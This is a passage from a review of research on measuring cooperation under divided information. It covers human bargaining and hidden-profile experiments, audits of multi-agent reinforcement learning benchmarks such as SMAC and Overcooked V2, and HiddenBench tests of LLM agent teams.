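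In the conditions without common knowledge, the informed $5 players lost more deals but got better terms when they did reach one, and the two effects cancelled out. Roth found that they couldn't have earned more by behaving as the uninformed $5 players did, so the lost deals don't show that they bargained badly. A benchmark that scored only the agreement rate would miss the better terms.

A high agreement rate can also hide unfairness. When it was common knowledge that only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal their prize. Crawford reports that many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for 50/50 anyway. A later experiment, *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found similar behaviour in buyers who valued an item highly. When sellers didn't know this, the buyers made lower offers, as if they valued the item less,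 and the sellers accepted.

Agreements also depended on whether the prizes were stated in dollars or in chips. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an earlier experiment in which each player could exchange chips for money at a private rate. When players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth, they mostly split the tickets equally, regardless of how many chips each could win. In a strategically equivalent game with prizes stated in dollars, knowing the other player's prize had moved agreements away from 50/50.

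Roth and Schoumaker then changed people's expectations while keeping the game the same. According to the slides, players with prizes of $40 and $10 spent their first 15 games bargaining with a computer that they believed was another person. The program pushed some players towards equal tickets and others towards equal money. They then played ten games against people from their own group and could see how each opponent had recently played. Players with different expectations obtained different payoffs. An agent's score may therefore depend on the bargaining habits it had before the test.

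### Bargaining with private values

In the ticket experiments, every split was better than no deal. In the uniform trading game from the theory section, a deal may not be worth making, and self-interested players can achieve at most 84% of the possible gain.

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) tested the double auction on people. Across eight experiments, the participants captured a large portion of the gains from trade, and their sealed bids broadly matched the theory's linear equilibrium.

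The linear equilibrium predicts behavior less well when people can talk first. Under it, a seller with a value of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 miss a worthwhile trade. If they first told each other their true values, they could both write down 0.50 and gain 0.10 each. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that pairs exceeded the equilibrium level of efficiency by coordinating on a single price that reflected both values, especially when they talked face to face.

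The theoretical limit already allows for talk, but it assumes that people will lie if they gain by it. In the example, a buyer who falsely claimed a value of 0.5 might bring the price down to 0.45 and gain 0.15. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, attribute the benefit of talk to bargainers revealing information and responding in kind.

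However, exceeding the limit doesn't require everyone to be honest. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* reconciles the theory with the experiments by assuming that a small proportion of people always state their true value and say that they are keen to trade. The others are strategic and use the conversation to signal a tougher position. If this is right, a score above the limit shows that the group includes some honest bargainers, but not that most are honest.

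Other evidence points the opposite way. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* discusses a 2004 experiment by Parco and Rapoport, who added a bonus from outside the trade to encourage honest offers. People agreed more often, but far less often than theory predicted, which Parco and Rapoport attributed to a strong inclination to misstate values. So people sometimes make dishonest offers even when honest ones would earn them more. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, by Backus, Blake and colleagues, describes the earlier evidence on whether communication prevents failed deals as ambivalent.

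Results also depend on what people can put in a deal. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler, 2022), people negotiating over several issues often traded the efficient set despite lacking information about individual issues, but this depended on being able to agree on bundles of issues. A benchmark that makes agents settle one issue at a time may produce failures that have little to do with the agents' willingness to cooperate.

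### Hidden profiles

Groups can fail to share information even when nobody has a reason to hide it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

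In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of its positive ones. Each member had a different pair of positives, so together the group had all eight. This is a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong option and the group can discover the right one only by combining what its members know separately.

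Stasser and Titus used two versions of the experiment. In one, every member's facts favoured B. In the other, two members' facts favoured B and two members' favoured C, which was supposed to start an argument and bring out the missing information. They told all participants that other members might have different facts.

| Facts before discussion | Members preferring A before | Members preferring A after | Groups choosing A |
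| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Divided, all members steered towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided, members steered towards B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Support for A fell slightly after discussion in the groups with divided facts, although discussion should have helped these groups most. Only seven of them chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who already preferred A.

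Stasser and Titus suggest two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a four-person group independently mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. The group will mostly discuss what everybody already knows, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

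A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. They also mentioned more common facts than unique ones, by about two standard deviations. Mentioning a larger share of the available unique facts was more closely related to better decisions than spending a larger share of the discussion on them.

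Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups choose between two professors for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A benchmark that counts messages, or even facts exchanged, could therefore give a high score to a team that mostly repeats what everyone already knows.

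*Beyond group level* reports that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even if they exchanged all the relevant information and coordinated perfectly. This is because people judge new facts in light of the preference they arrived with. An evaluator should therefore check whether the decisive facts came up before blaming a team's failure on its communication.

Several methods help to some extent. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more emotional conflict, and the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, recommends asking people to recall what they know before the meeting. It also says that groups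 share more of their unique information when their members disagree. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement and found no such benefit, so it may matter what the members disagree about. If nobody starts out supporting A, arguing over B and C gives nobody a reason to defend A.

The best kind of team may also depend on how information is distributed. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups clues to a crime. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect. When each member had some unique clues, groups containing people who knew each other did better. The strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, while the groups of acquaintances pooled their information. Someone who ranked the teams only when all clues were shared would have picked the wrong ones for the version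 with unique clues.

### From people to LLM agents

Benchmark designers can copy the methods of these experiments even if LLM agents produce different results. They should run each task twice, once with the facts divided among the agents and once with every agent seeing all of them. Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups chose A only 83% of the time, so the other groups' wrong choices can't all be attributed to divided information.

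Designers also need to control what each agent knows about the others' knowledge, which is easy to leave out of a prompt. Roth and Murnighan's method would work here. The designer gives both agents the same paragraph stating who knows what, and tells each that the other has received it too. To test the effect of common knowledge, the designer can replace this paragraph with one that leaves each agent unsure what the other knows, but must keep the private facts and payoffs the same.

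LLM agents are likely to produce different numbers. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so participants had to rely on memory. An LLM agent can usually consult its instructions throughout because they stay in its context, which should make forgetting less of a problem. The sampling effect doesn't depend on forgetting, but my calculation assumed that members choose independently which facts to mention. Four copies of one model might all choose the same facts. If they always did, a fact known to all four would come up only 30% of the time, the same as a fact known to one.

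Bargaining results may transfer even less reliably. Dollars were worth something to Roth and Murnighan's participants outside the laboratory, but points usually have no such value for an LLM agent. It might treat them like chips, or it might imitate the ideas about fairness in the human text it learned from. Talking worked best face to face in Valley and colleagues' experiments, whereas LLM agents usually exchange text. (Lu, Yuan and McLeod found no effect of the communication medium in hidden-profile groups, so this difference may matter less there.)

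Descriptions of the experiments may also be in LLM agents' training data. A model that has learned how Stasser and Titus's election puzzle works could request unique facts from its teammates in that task, then fail to do so in an unfamiliar one. Changing the names and the story would make recognition less likely. Human comparison groups, like those in HiddenBench, a hidden-profile benchmark for LLM agents, can show whether a rewritten task is still difficult for people.

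## Audits of team-game benchmarks

Since 2022, researchers have checked whether several well-known team games test cooperation under partial observability. They removed part of what the agents could see or remember and measured whether they still did well. All the agents learned by reinforcement learning, so the results concern the games and the training methods, not LLM agents.

### Winning at StarCraft without looking

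In SMAC, each agent controls one soldier and sees only its surroundings. By 2022, learning algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most of its 14 maps. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that agents could win many of these battles without seeing their surroundings.

In one audit, researchers trained agents that received only the current time step and their own ID number. Such agents follow an open-loop policy, a fixed schedule of actions. An agent might always move left at step 1 and attack at step 9, whatever the enemy does. If every battle starts in the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, some fixed schedule is as good as any strategy that uses observations. The schedule also coordinates the team's actions, since every agent knows the time step.

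Ellis and colleagues used two popular learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. With MAPPO, blind agents did as well as sighted ones on some maps, and on others they did much worse but still won often. With QMIX, blind agents did well on several of the harder maps. They failed completely on only four maps, including Corridor, where six soldiers have to block a narrow passage against 24 enemies.

QMIX also estimates how much reward the team can still expect at each point in a battle. Ellis and colleagues tried to predict these estimates from the time step alone. The typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%, so the time step contained most of the information that QMIX's estimates used.

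A blind team that wins proves that a team can win without the ability being tested. But a blind team may lose on Corridor because its soldiers need to see what the enemy is doing, so the loss doesn't show that they need anything from each other.

SMACv2 gives each battle random unit types and starting positions. Either the two armies start as mirror images, or the enemy surrounds the team. Ellis and colleagues also replaced SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit type's real ones. Blind agents no longer learned a good policy on any map, and sighted agents won only about half their battles against equal armies. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) makes a similar criticism of SMAC and introduces a noisier version called MessySMAC.

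Random starts force agents to use their observations, but the agents may still not need a teammate's information. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choices and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own view. SMAC soldiers can see further than they can shoot, and the armies start close together, so each soldier usually sees what it needs.

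They therefore built a separate version, the extended partial observability challenge, with six soldiers against five. The first soldier to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each teammate has one chance, with probability p, of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. When p was 1, the agents came close to solving the task in some cases. When p was 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and p = 0.5 was about as hard.

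This comparison is a good test because it changes who can see what while keeping the battle the same. However, SMAC normally gives each agent a list of the attacks currently possible. This list leaked enough information that there was little difference between p = 0 and p = 1, so Ellis and colleagues had to remove it.

On the ordinary SMACv2 maps, which don't include this change, *AgentMixer* (2024) found that agents with partial views did about as well as a MAPPO baseline that received the full state. This fits the worry that SMACv2 makes agents use their observations but still hides little information that they would need to get from each other.

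### What OvercookedV2 changed

Overcooked V1 shows both chefs the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other about the state. It has still been a popular test of zero-shot coordination, or working with a partner the agent has never trained with. Researchers usually test this by training several pairs separately and then swapping partners. The self-play score is what agents earn with their training partner, and the cross-play score is what they earn after the swap.

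In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked why scores fall when partners are swapped. The partners might follow incompatible plans, or one chef might reach a position that the other never saw in training. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained ten agents in the usual way and another ten whose practice games started from many different situations. They collected these situations from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could become familiar with more situations without learning a shared plan with other agents.

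The table gives results for three V1 kitchens where swapping partners hurt performance and for three of the six kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed for V2.

| Kitchen | Usual training, own partner | Usual training, new partner | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, new partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| V1 Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
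| V1 Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| V2 Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| V2 Test-Time Protocol Wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| V2 Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

In V1, varied starts nearly eliminated the drop in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that V1 mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and isn't suitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the 118-point gap remained. The other two of the five V1 kitchens had hardly any drop to begin with.

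V2 limits each chef's view to a set distance and adds several ingredients and recipes. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on an indicator that chefs can see only from nearby. Designers can also randomise the starting positions and let a chef give up points to reveal the recipe by pressing a button. They can deduct points for the wrong dish too, which is how scores can fall below zero.

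The new kitchens offer different ways to pass on the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, a chef can use the button. Test-Time Protocol has no button, but both chefs find out when a delivery succeeds, so they can develop a code by trial and error during the game. Demo Cook has neither, so the informed chef has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot.

In most of these kitchens, varied starts did little to help agents work with new partners. Agents scored well with their training partners because they had invented private codes, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner didn't know the code, and the pair often stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Demo Cook Simple was a partial exception, where varied starts cut the drop in score with new partners by more than half.

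A high self-play score in one of these kitchens suggests that the chefs are passing information to each other, but only a cross-play score can show whether they can pass it to anyone else. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness. In its case study, agents that trained together learned conventions that let them ignore both their observations and their memory, and these conventions failed with partners that did not adapt.

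Researchers who use V2 also have to prevent leaks of hidden information. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses Demo Cook Simple to test agents that share where their attention is directed. The experimenters share a partner's attention only within the area that the receiving agent can see, because attention outside that area could reveal the recipe.

### How the 2026 audit works

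The broadest audit so far, by Tessera and colleagues (2026), covers 37 scenarios: three small navigation tasks from MPE, 12 maps from SMAX (a reimplementation of SMAC), 16 Overcooked kitchens, two-player Hanabi, and five MaBrax tasks in which several agents control different joints of one simulated robot. Nine of the SMAX maps follow SMACv1 and three follow SMACv2. Five of the kitchens are from Overcooked V1 and 11 are from V2.

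Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory using two learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. Both adjust an agent's behaviour in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. IPPO bases that expectation on each agent's own information, while MAPPO uses information from the whole team during training, though each agent still acts on its own view. They ran each setup 10 times, each from a different random starting point (seed). In Overcooked V1 they used only IPPO, because both chefs see everything.

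The memory gap compares average scores:

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory),

where J is the average score after training. Tessera and colleagues paired runs that shared a seed, scenario and algorithm, and used a one-sided statistical test to check whether the typical difference was above zero (p < 0.05).

The other measures come from information theory. I(x; y | z) is the amount by which learning x reduces uncertainty about y for an observer who already knows z. Suppose a chef is standing between the onions and the tomatoes. An observer who knows only the chef's current view would give each ingredient a 50% chance of being picked next, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the observer also knows which recipe the chef saw earlier and can then predict the choice with 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits remain, so the chef's history has supplied 0.53 bits.

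In the formulas below, oᵢ is agent i's current observation, aᵢ is its current action, and hᵢ is its history of earlier observations and actions.

- History-action relevance is I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ). It measures how much an agent's history helps to predict its action once its current view is known, as in the chef example.
- Private information flow is I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ). It measures how much agent i's information helps to predict agent j's action beyond everything that j has seen and done.
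- Same-step action coupling is I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ). It measures whether two simultaneous actions are linked in a way that the agents' current views don't explain, for example because the agents have settled into separate roles.
- Directed influence over time is the average of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ) over all time steps. It measures how much agent i's past helps to predict j's next action beyond j's own past. It leaves out what the agents see now.

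Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty left to explain, so a value of 1 means that the extra information removes all of it.

With limited data, these estimates can be above zero even when there is no real link. To set a baseline, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which preserved how often the agent took each action but broke any link to timing or to other agents. They recalculated every measure on the shuffled data and counted a property as present if the real value was higher than the shuffled average. For each scenario, they used the highest value from any agent under any training method, so a property counted as absent only if no version of the team showed it.

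### What the audit found

The table shows the number of scenarios in which each property appeared.

| Benchmark | Memory improved scores | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMACv1-style | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
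| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

History-action relevance was above the baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved scores in 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track the past without benefiting from it, and that success on popular benchmarks often doesn't require the reasoning that a Dec-POMDP is supposed to demand.

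MPE was the only benchmark with every property in every scenario. In its Speaker-Listener task, only the speaker can see the target and only the listener can move. The speaker guides the listener through a narrow message channel. This task had the largest memory gap and the highest directed influence of the three MPE tasks. In Simple Reference, where the agents have a wider channel and each sees the other's goal at every step, private information flow and directed influence stayed low. A small task can therefore test communication well if it gives one agent information that only the other can use.

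Memory helped on every SMAX map, but this may not contradict the success of blind agents in SMAC. The blind agents received the time step as input, and a network with memory can count steps itself, so memory may have helped in SMAX by letting agents track time rather than infer hidden information. SMAX is also separate software from SMAC, so a blind strategy that worked in one might fail in the other.

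Private information flow appeared in 67% of both the SMACv1-style and the SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have achieved its designers' aim of making teammates' information more important. However, Ellis and colleagues pursued that aim mainly through the extended partial observability challenge, which isn't among the 37 scenarios. There were also only three SMACv2-style maps, so one different result would have changed their figure to 33% or 100%.

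The redesign of Overcooked, V2, looks more successful by this measure. Private information flow appears in nine of its 11 kitchens, compared with one of five in the original. Tessera and colleagues take this as evidence that the measure works, because V2 was built to hide information from one of the chefs.

### Problems with the measures

As Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, all of these measures describe trained agents. Agents trained with a different algorithm might use more or less memory to play the same game.

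Hanabi shows why this matters. Agents with memory scored only 0.279 points higher than agents without it, which was not statistically significant. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of memory. If memoryless agents had played Hanabi almost perfectly, that would have shown that the game doesn't need memory. Two groups of agents that score about the same because neither has learned to use the past can't show this. (Some Hanabi software also lists past hints in the current observation, which gives memoryless agents a record of them.)

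*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports a new best Hanabi score for two-player teams whose members trained separately. The researchers used IPPO agents with memory and got this result by giving them a larger bonus for varying their choices. When the weight on this bonus was 0.01, as in the audit, agents scored very well with their training partners and very badly with others. At 0.05, they did almost as well with new partners as with their own. This shows how much one training setting can change how Hanabi agents play, but it doesn't settle whether memory helps.

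The Overcooked results have a similar problem. Memory, like extra information, can't lower the best possible score, because an agent can ignore it. Yet agents with memory typically scored 220 points lower than those without it in one V1 kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, and did worse in nine of the 11 V2 kitchens. The zeros in the table therefore partly reflect how hard these agents were to train. Gessler and colleagues included memory in their own V2 agents.

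Private information flow has a more basic flaw. An exact calculation would give zero even for a team that communicates perfectly, as long as the agents make their random choices independently. In a Dec-POMDP, agent j acts only on what it has itself seen and done, plus any random choice of its own. If its partner has told it the recipe, the message is already part of j's history, and otherwise j can't act on the recipe. Either way, the partner's information can't improve a prediction of j's actions that already uses everything j knows.

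The positive values must then come from imperfect estimates. If an estimator makes poor use of j's own history, the partner's data may fill in some of what it missed. Errors of this kind can be large in estimates of history-action relevance. A memoryless agent acts only on its current view, so its true history-action relevance is zero. But in one MaBrax task, the audit estimated 0.46 for memoryless IPPO agents and 0.02 for those with memory.

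Shuffling doesn't correct this error, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations. The shuffled data then contain no leftover correlation that a partner's data could account for. A better baseline would keep each agent's actions matched to its own history and replace the partner's data with data from a similar moment in another episode.

The cut-off is also lenient. If there were no real link and each estimate were equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, a kitchen tested with two training methods would produce at least one false positive 75% of the time, and a kitchen tested with four would do so 94% of the time. The real error rate is evidently lower, since only one V1 kitchen showed private information flow. But the comparison between V1 and V2 is uneven, because each kitchen had two chances to pass in V1 and four in V2.

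Still, for memoryless IPPO agents, the estimate rose in V2 in four of the five kitchens that appear in both versions, for example from 0.01 to 0.05 in Counter Circuit and from 0.08 to 0.12 in Asymmetric Advantages. The increase could happen simply because the chefs now see different things, so a partner's view contains clues that the estimator can't get from the chef's own. It is good evidence that V2 divides information between the chefs, but weaker evidence that they share it.

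### Tasks that need two agents

A task can test cooperation even if teammates have nothing to tell each other, as long as it requires them to act together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) distinguishes required cooperation, where the team can't reach its goal unless every member takes part, from tasks that one member could complete alone. Most of the original Overcooked kitchens are tasks of the second kind, so a human can make all the soup while the agent stays out of the way, and the team gets the same score as a pair that worked together.

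To tell such teams apart, Biswas and colleagues describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects. Two actions by different players are interdependent if one creates a condition that the other needs:

effects(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ preconditions(aᵢ at time t + k).

For example, one chef puts an onion on the counter, and the other later picks it up. The exchange counts as constructive only if the onion ends up contributing to the goal and the chefs aren't just passing it back and forth.

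Biswas and colleagues paired agents designed for zero-shot coordination with human participants and with a learned model of human play. In tasks that required cooperation, teams that earned higher rewards also showed more constructive interdependence, but in other tasks teams often earned high rewards with very little of it. The agents seldom started an exchange and didn't respond when their partner started one, even when the partner followed a known coordination policy.

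Low interdependence alone doesn't show poor cooperation. Two chefs who make separate soups may have found an efficient division of labour, and keeping out of each other's way in a cramped kitchen also takes coordination. The agents' failure to respond to their partners is stronger evidence of poor cooperation, because when an agent ignores an onion its partner left on the counter for it, the partner's trip is wasted.

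In Level-Based Foraging, each agent and food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined levels are at least as high as the item's. If two agents are at levels 1 and 2, neither can collect a level 3 item alone, so they must collect it at the same moment. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) recommends this game, particularly on large grids, because agents have to search for a target together before collecting it together.

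"An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks" argues that the popular benchmarks SMAC and Google Research Football emphasise skills such as surviving attacks and preventing goals, which matter less in purely cooperative work. Many algorithms that had achieved the best results on those two benchmarks did worse than standard algorithms on some of the fully cooperative tasks. Better results against a scripted opponent may therefore be weak evidence of better teamwork.

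Level-Based Foraging requires joint action more strictly, but only if designers choose the levels carefully, because a level-2 agent can collect a level-2 item alone. Designers can check whether a task needs more than one agent by having a single agent attempt it. Experimenters also use this comparison with teams of LLM agents.

The game also doesn't guarantee that agents need each other's information. If both can see the whole grid, they only have to choose the same item, which they could do by always starting with the one nearest the top left corner. To test both kinds of dependence, a designer could show the food's location to only one agent, require both to collect it together, and then run the same task with both agents seeing the location. If the scores were the same, the designer would still need to check that the hidden location hadn't leaked before concluding that the agents had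 communicated it.

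## Experiments that divide information within a team

Researchers have tested teams of LLM agents that share a goal, varying only how the facts are divided among them. No agent gains by withholding a fact, so conflicting interests can't explain a low score. The agents may still fail to mention a fact, fail to use one they are told, or lack the skill to solve the task even with all the facts.

### An evacuation puzzle

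*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. As in Stasser and Titus's election task, the facts given to everyone favour a wrong option.

In one task, four agents lead a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and some walking trails lead to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Based on these seven facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

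Each agent also has one fact of its own.

| Agent | Private fact | What the agent might conclude alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. | The bridge is still usable. |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. | The river will rise by an unknown amount. |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel. | Traffic is using the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck. | The supplies will be late. |

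Agents 1 and 2 can work out together that the river will flood the bridge, and agents 3 and 4 can work out that the fire has cut off the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, which the mudslide didn't reach.

A team that shares three of the four facts will probably still get this wrong. If agent 4 never mentions the fire, the others can rule out West City, but East Town still looks better than North Hill. Suppose each private fact comes up with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Then all four come up in only 24% of discussions (0.7⁴), so a team can share most of what it knows and still have a low score.

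### Filtering the tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from published experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write 200 more. They then gave each of the 200 to teams of GPT-4.1 agents, ten times with all the facts and ten times with the facts divided among the agents, and recorded the agents' choices before any discussion. A task passed if agents with all the facts chose correctly at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own facts did so at most 20% of the time, and 57 of the 200 did.

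The 80% threshold removes tasks that are too hard even for an agent that knows everything, and the 20% threshold removes tasks that an agent can solve without its teammates. The 20% threshold also ensures that the divided facts mislead, since guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time.

GPT-4.1 therefore wrote and filtered 88% of the benchmark, working from one example, another version of the evacuation story in which West City is the right answer. The answer key seems mostly sound despite the risk that it reflects quirks of GPT-4.1's judgement, because Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the official answer 98.1% of the time when it had all the facts. The divided facts also misled every other model, with accuracy before discussion ranging from 8.2% to 21.7%. The filter used only choices made before discussion, so it didn't favour tasks on which groups fail to communicate.

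The 80% control doesn't hold for every model or every hand-written task, though. The weakest model chose correctly only 43.5% of the time with all the facts, so its group score should be judged against a lower ceiling. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.3% on the three hand-written tasks, so at least one would have failed the filter. This matters because several follow-up experiments use only these three tasks.

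### Groups compared with single agents

On average across the 15 models, 30.1% of agents in groups with divided facts chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% of single agents who had all the facts.

Li and colleagues also recruited 24 groups of four people online in 2025 and gave them the three hand-written tasks. Each person earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was correct, so nobody gained by misleading the others. The last column of the table shows each group's gain in accuracy from talking, as a share of the gap between the starting accuracy and the accuracy with all the facts.

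| Group | Tasks | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | Same 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

People did worse than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but better when the facts were divided within a group. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best group score of any model. Its score isn't directly comparable with the human one because it comes from the whole benchmark, but it shows that some 2025 models could recover more than half of the loss from dividing the facts without help.

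A model's skill at solving the tasks alone was a poor predictor of its group score. With reasoning set to minimal, GPT-5 scored 75 points lower in a group than it did when given all the facts. Discussion changed GPT-5-Nano's accuracy by less than half a point. Both did worse in groups than older and smaller models such as GPT-4.1-Mini.

The headline comparison changes two things at once, because the fully informed agents have more facts and also answer without a discussion. Discussion itself could hurt performance, for example if agents talk each other out of correct answers, but the experiments with forced disclosure below suggest that this isn't the main problem.

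GPT-4.1 groups also tended to do worse as they grew. Three agents reached 51.4% after discussion, four reached 32.1%, five 18.0%, six 28.3% and seven 2.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents amplifies the failure. But their instructions for writing tasks call for one private fact per agent and make every fact necessary, so a group of seven has to share seven facts and a group of three only three. If each fact independently had a 0.8 probability of coming up, the chance of hearing them all would fall from 51% to 21% even if the agents communicated just as well. The results for groups of five, six and seven also come from only five tasks per group size. An experiment could isolate the effect of size by keeping the number of private facts fixed and adding agents who have none.

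### Telling agents that their facts differ

The standard HiddenBench prompt doesn't tell agents that their teammates have different information. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same list has no reason to recite it, so the low scores might reflect a reasonable misunderstanding of the situation. (People do badly on hidden profiles even after a warning, as Stasser and Titus found.)

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions for GPT-4.1 on the three hand-written tasks.

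| Instruction | Correct after discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 23.3% |
| Think step by step | 22.2% |
| Be cooperative (two versions) | 20.0% and 24.2% |
| Your information differs from the others' | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |
| No discussion, all facts from the start | 73.3% |

Telling agents about the information asymmetry closed about a quarter of the remaining gap, and telling them to share everything closed almost half. Not realising that teammates lacked information therefore seems to explain some of the failure but not most of it. Asking agents to cooperate made no clear difference, which makes sense if they were already trying to help but didn't realise what their teammates lacked.

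The prompt template also tells agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. In the evacuation task, an agent has eight facts and can't fit them all in one message, even if it's told to share everything. Fifteen rounds should be enough to share them all, but the agents may agree on an answer before the important facts come up. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20, though the drop could be noise because there were only three tasks.

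### Changing how the team talks

In another set of experiments, Li and colleagues used 18 tasks and changed how agents shared information during the discussion. In one version, each agent's first message automatically included all of its information. In another, a "secretary" agent followed every round with a summary of what the others had disclosed so far.

They also tried a structured protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol includes no statement that the agents' information differs.

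| Model | Free discussion | Secretary | Structured protocol | Everything disclosed at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 24.1% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | Not reported | 74.3% | Not reported |

When the agents had all the facts in the first round, they nearly always chose correctly. So they could use divided facts once somebody had stated them together, and discussion didn't lead them to the wrong choice. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail because they don't bring out the facts, not because they reason badly about them.

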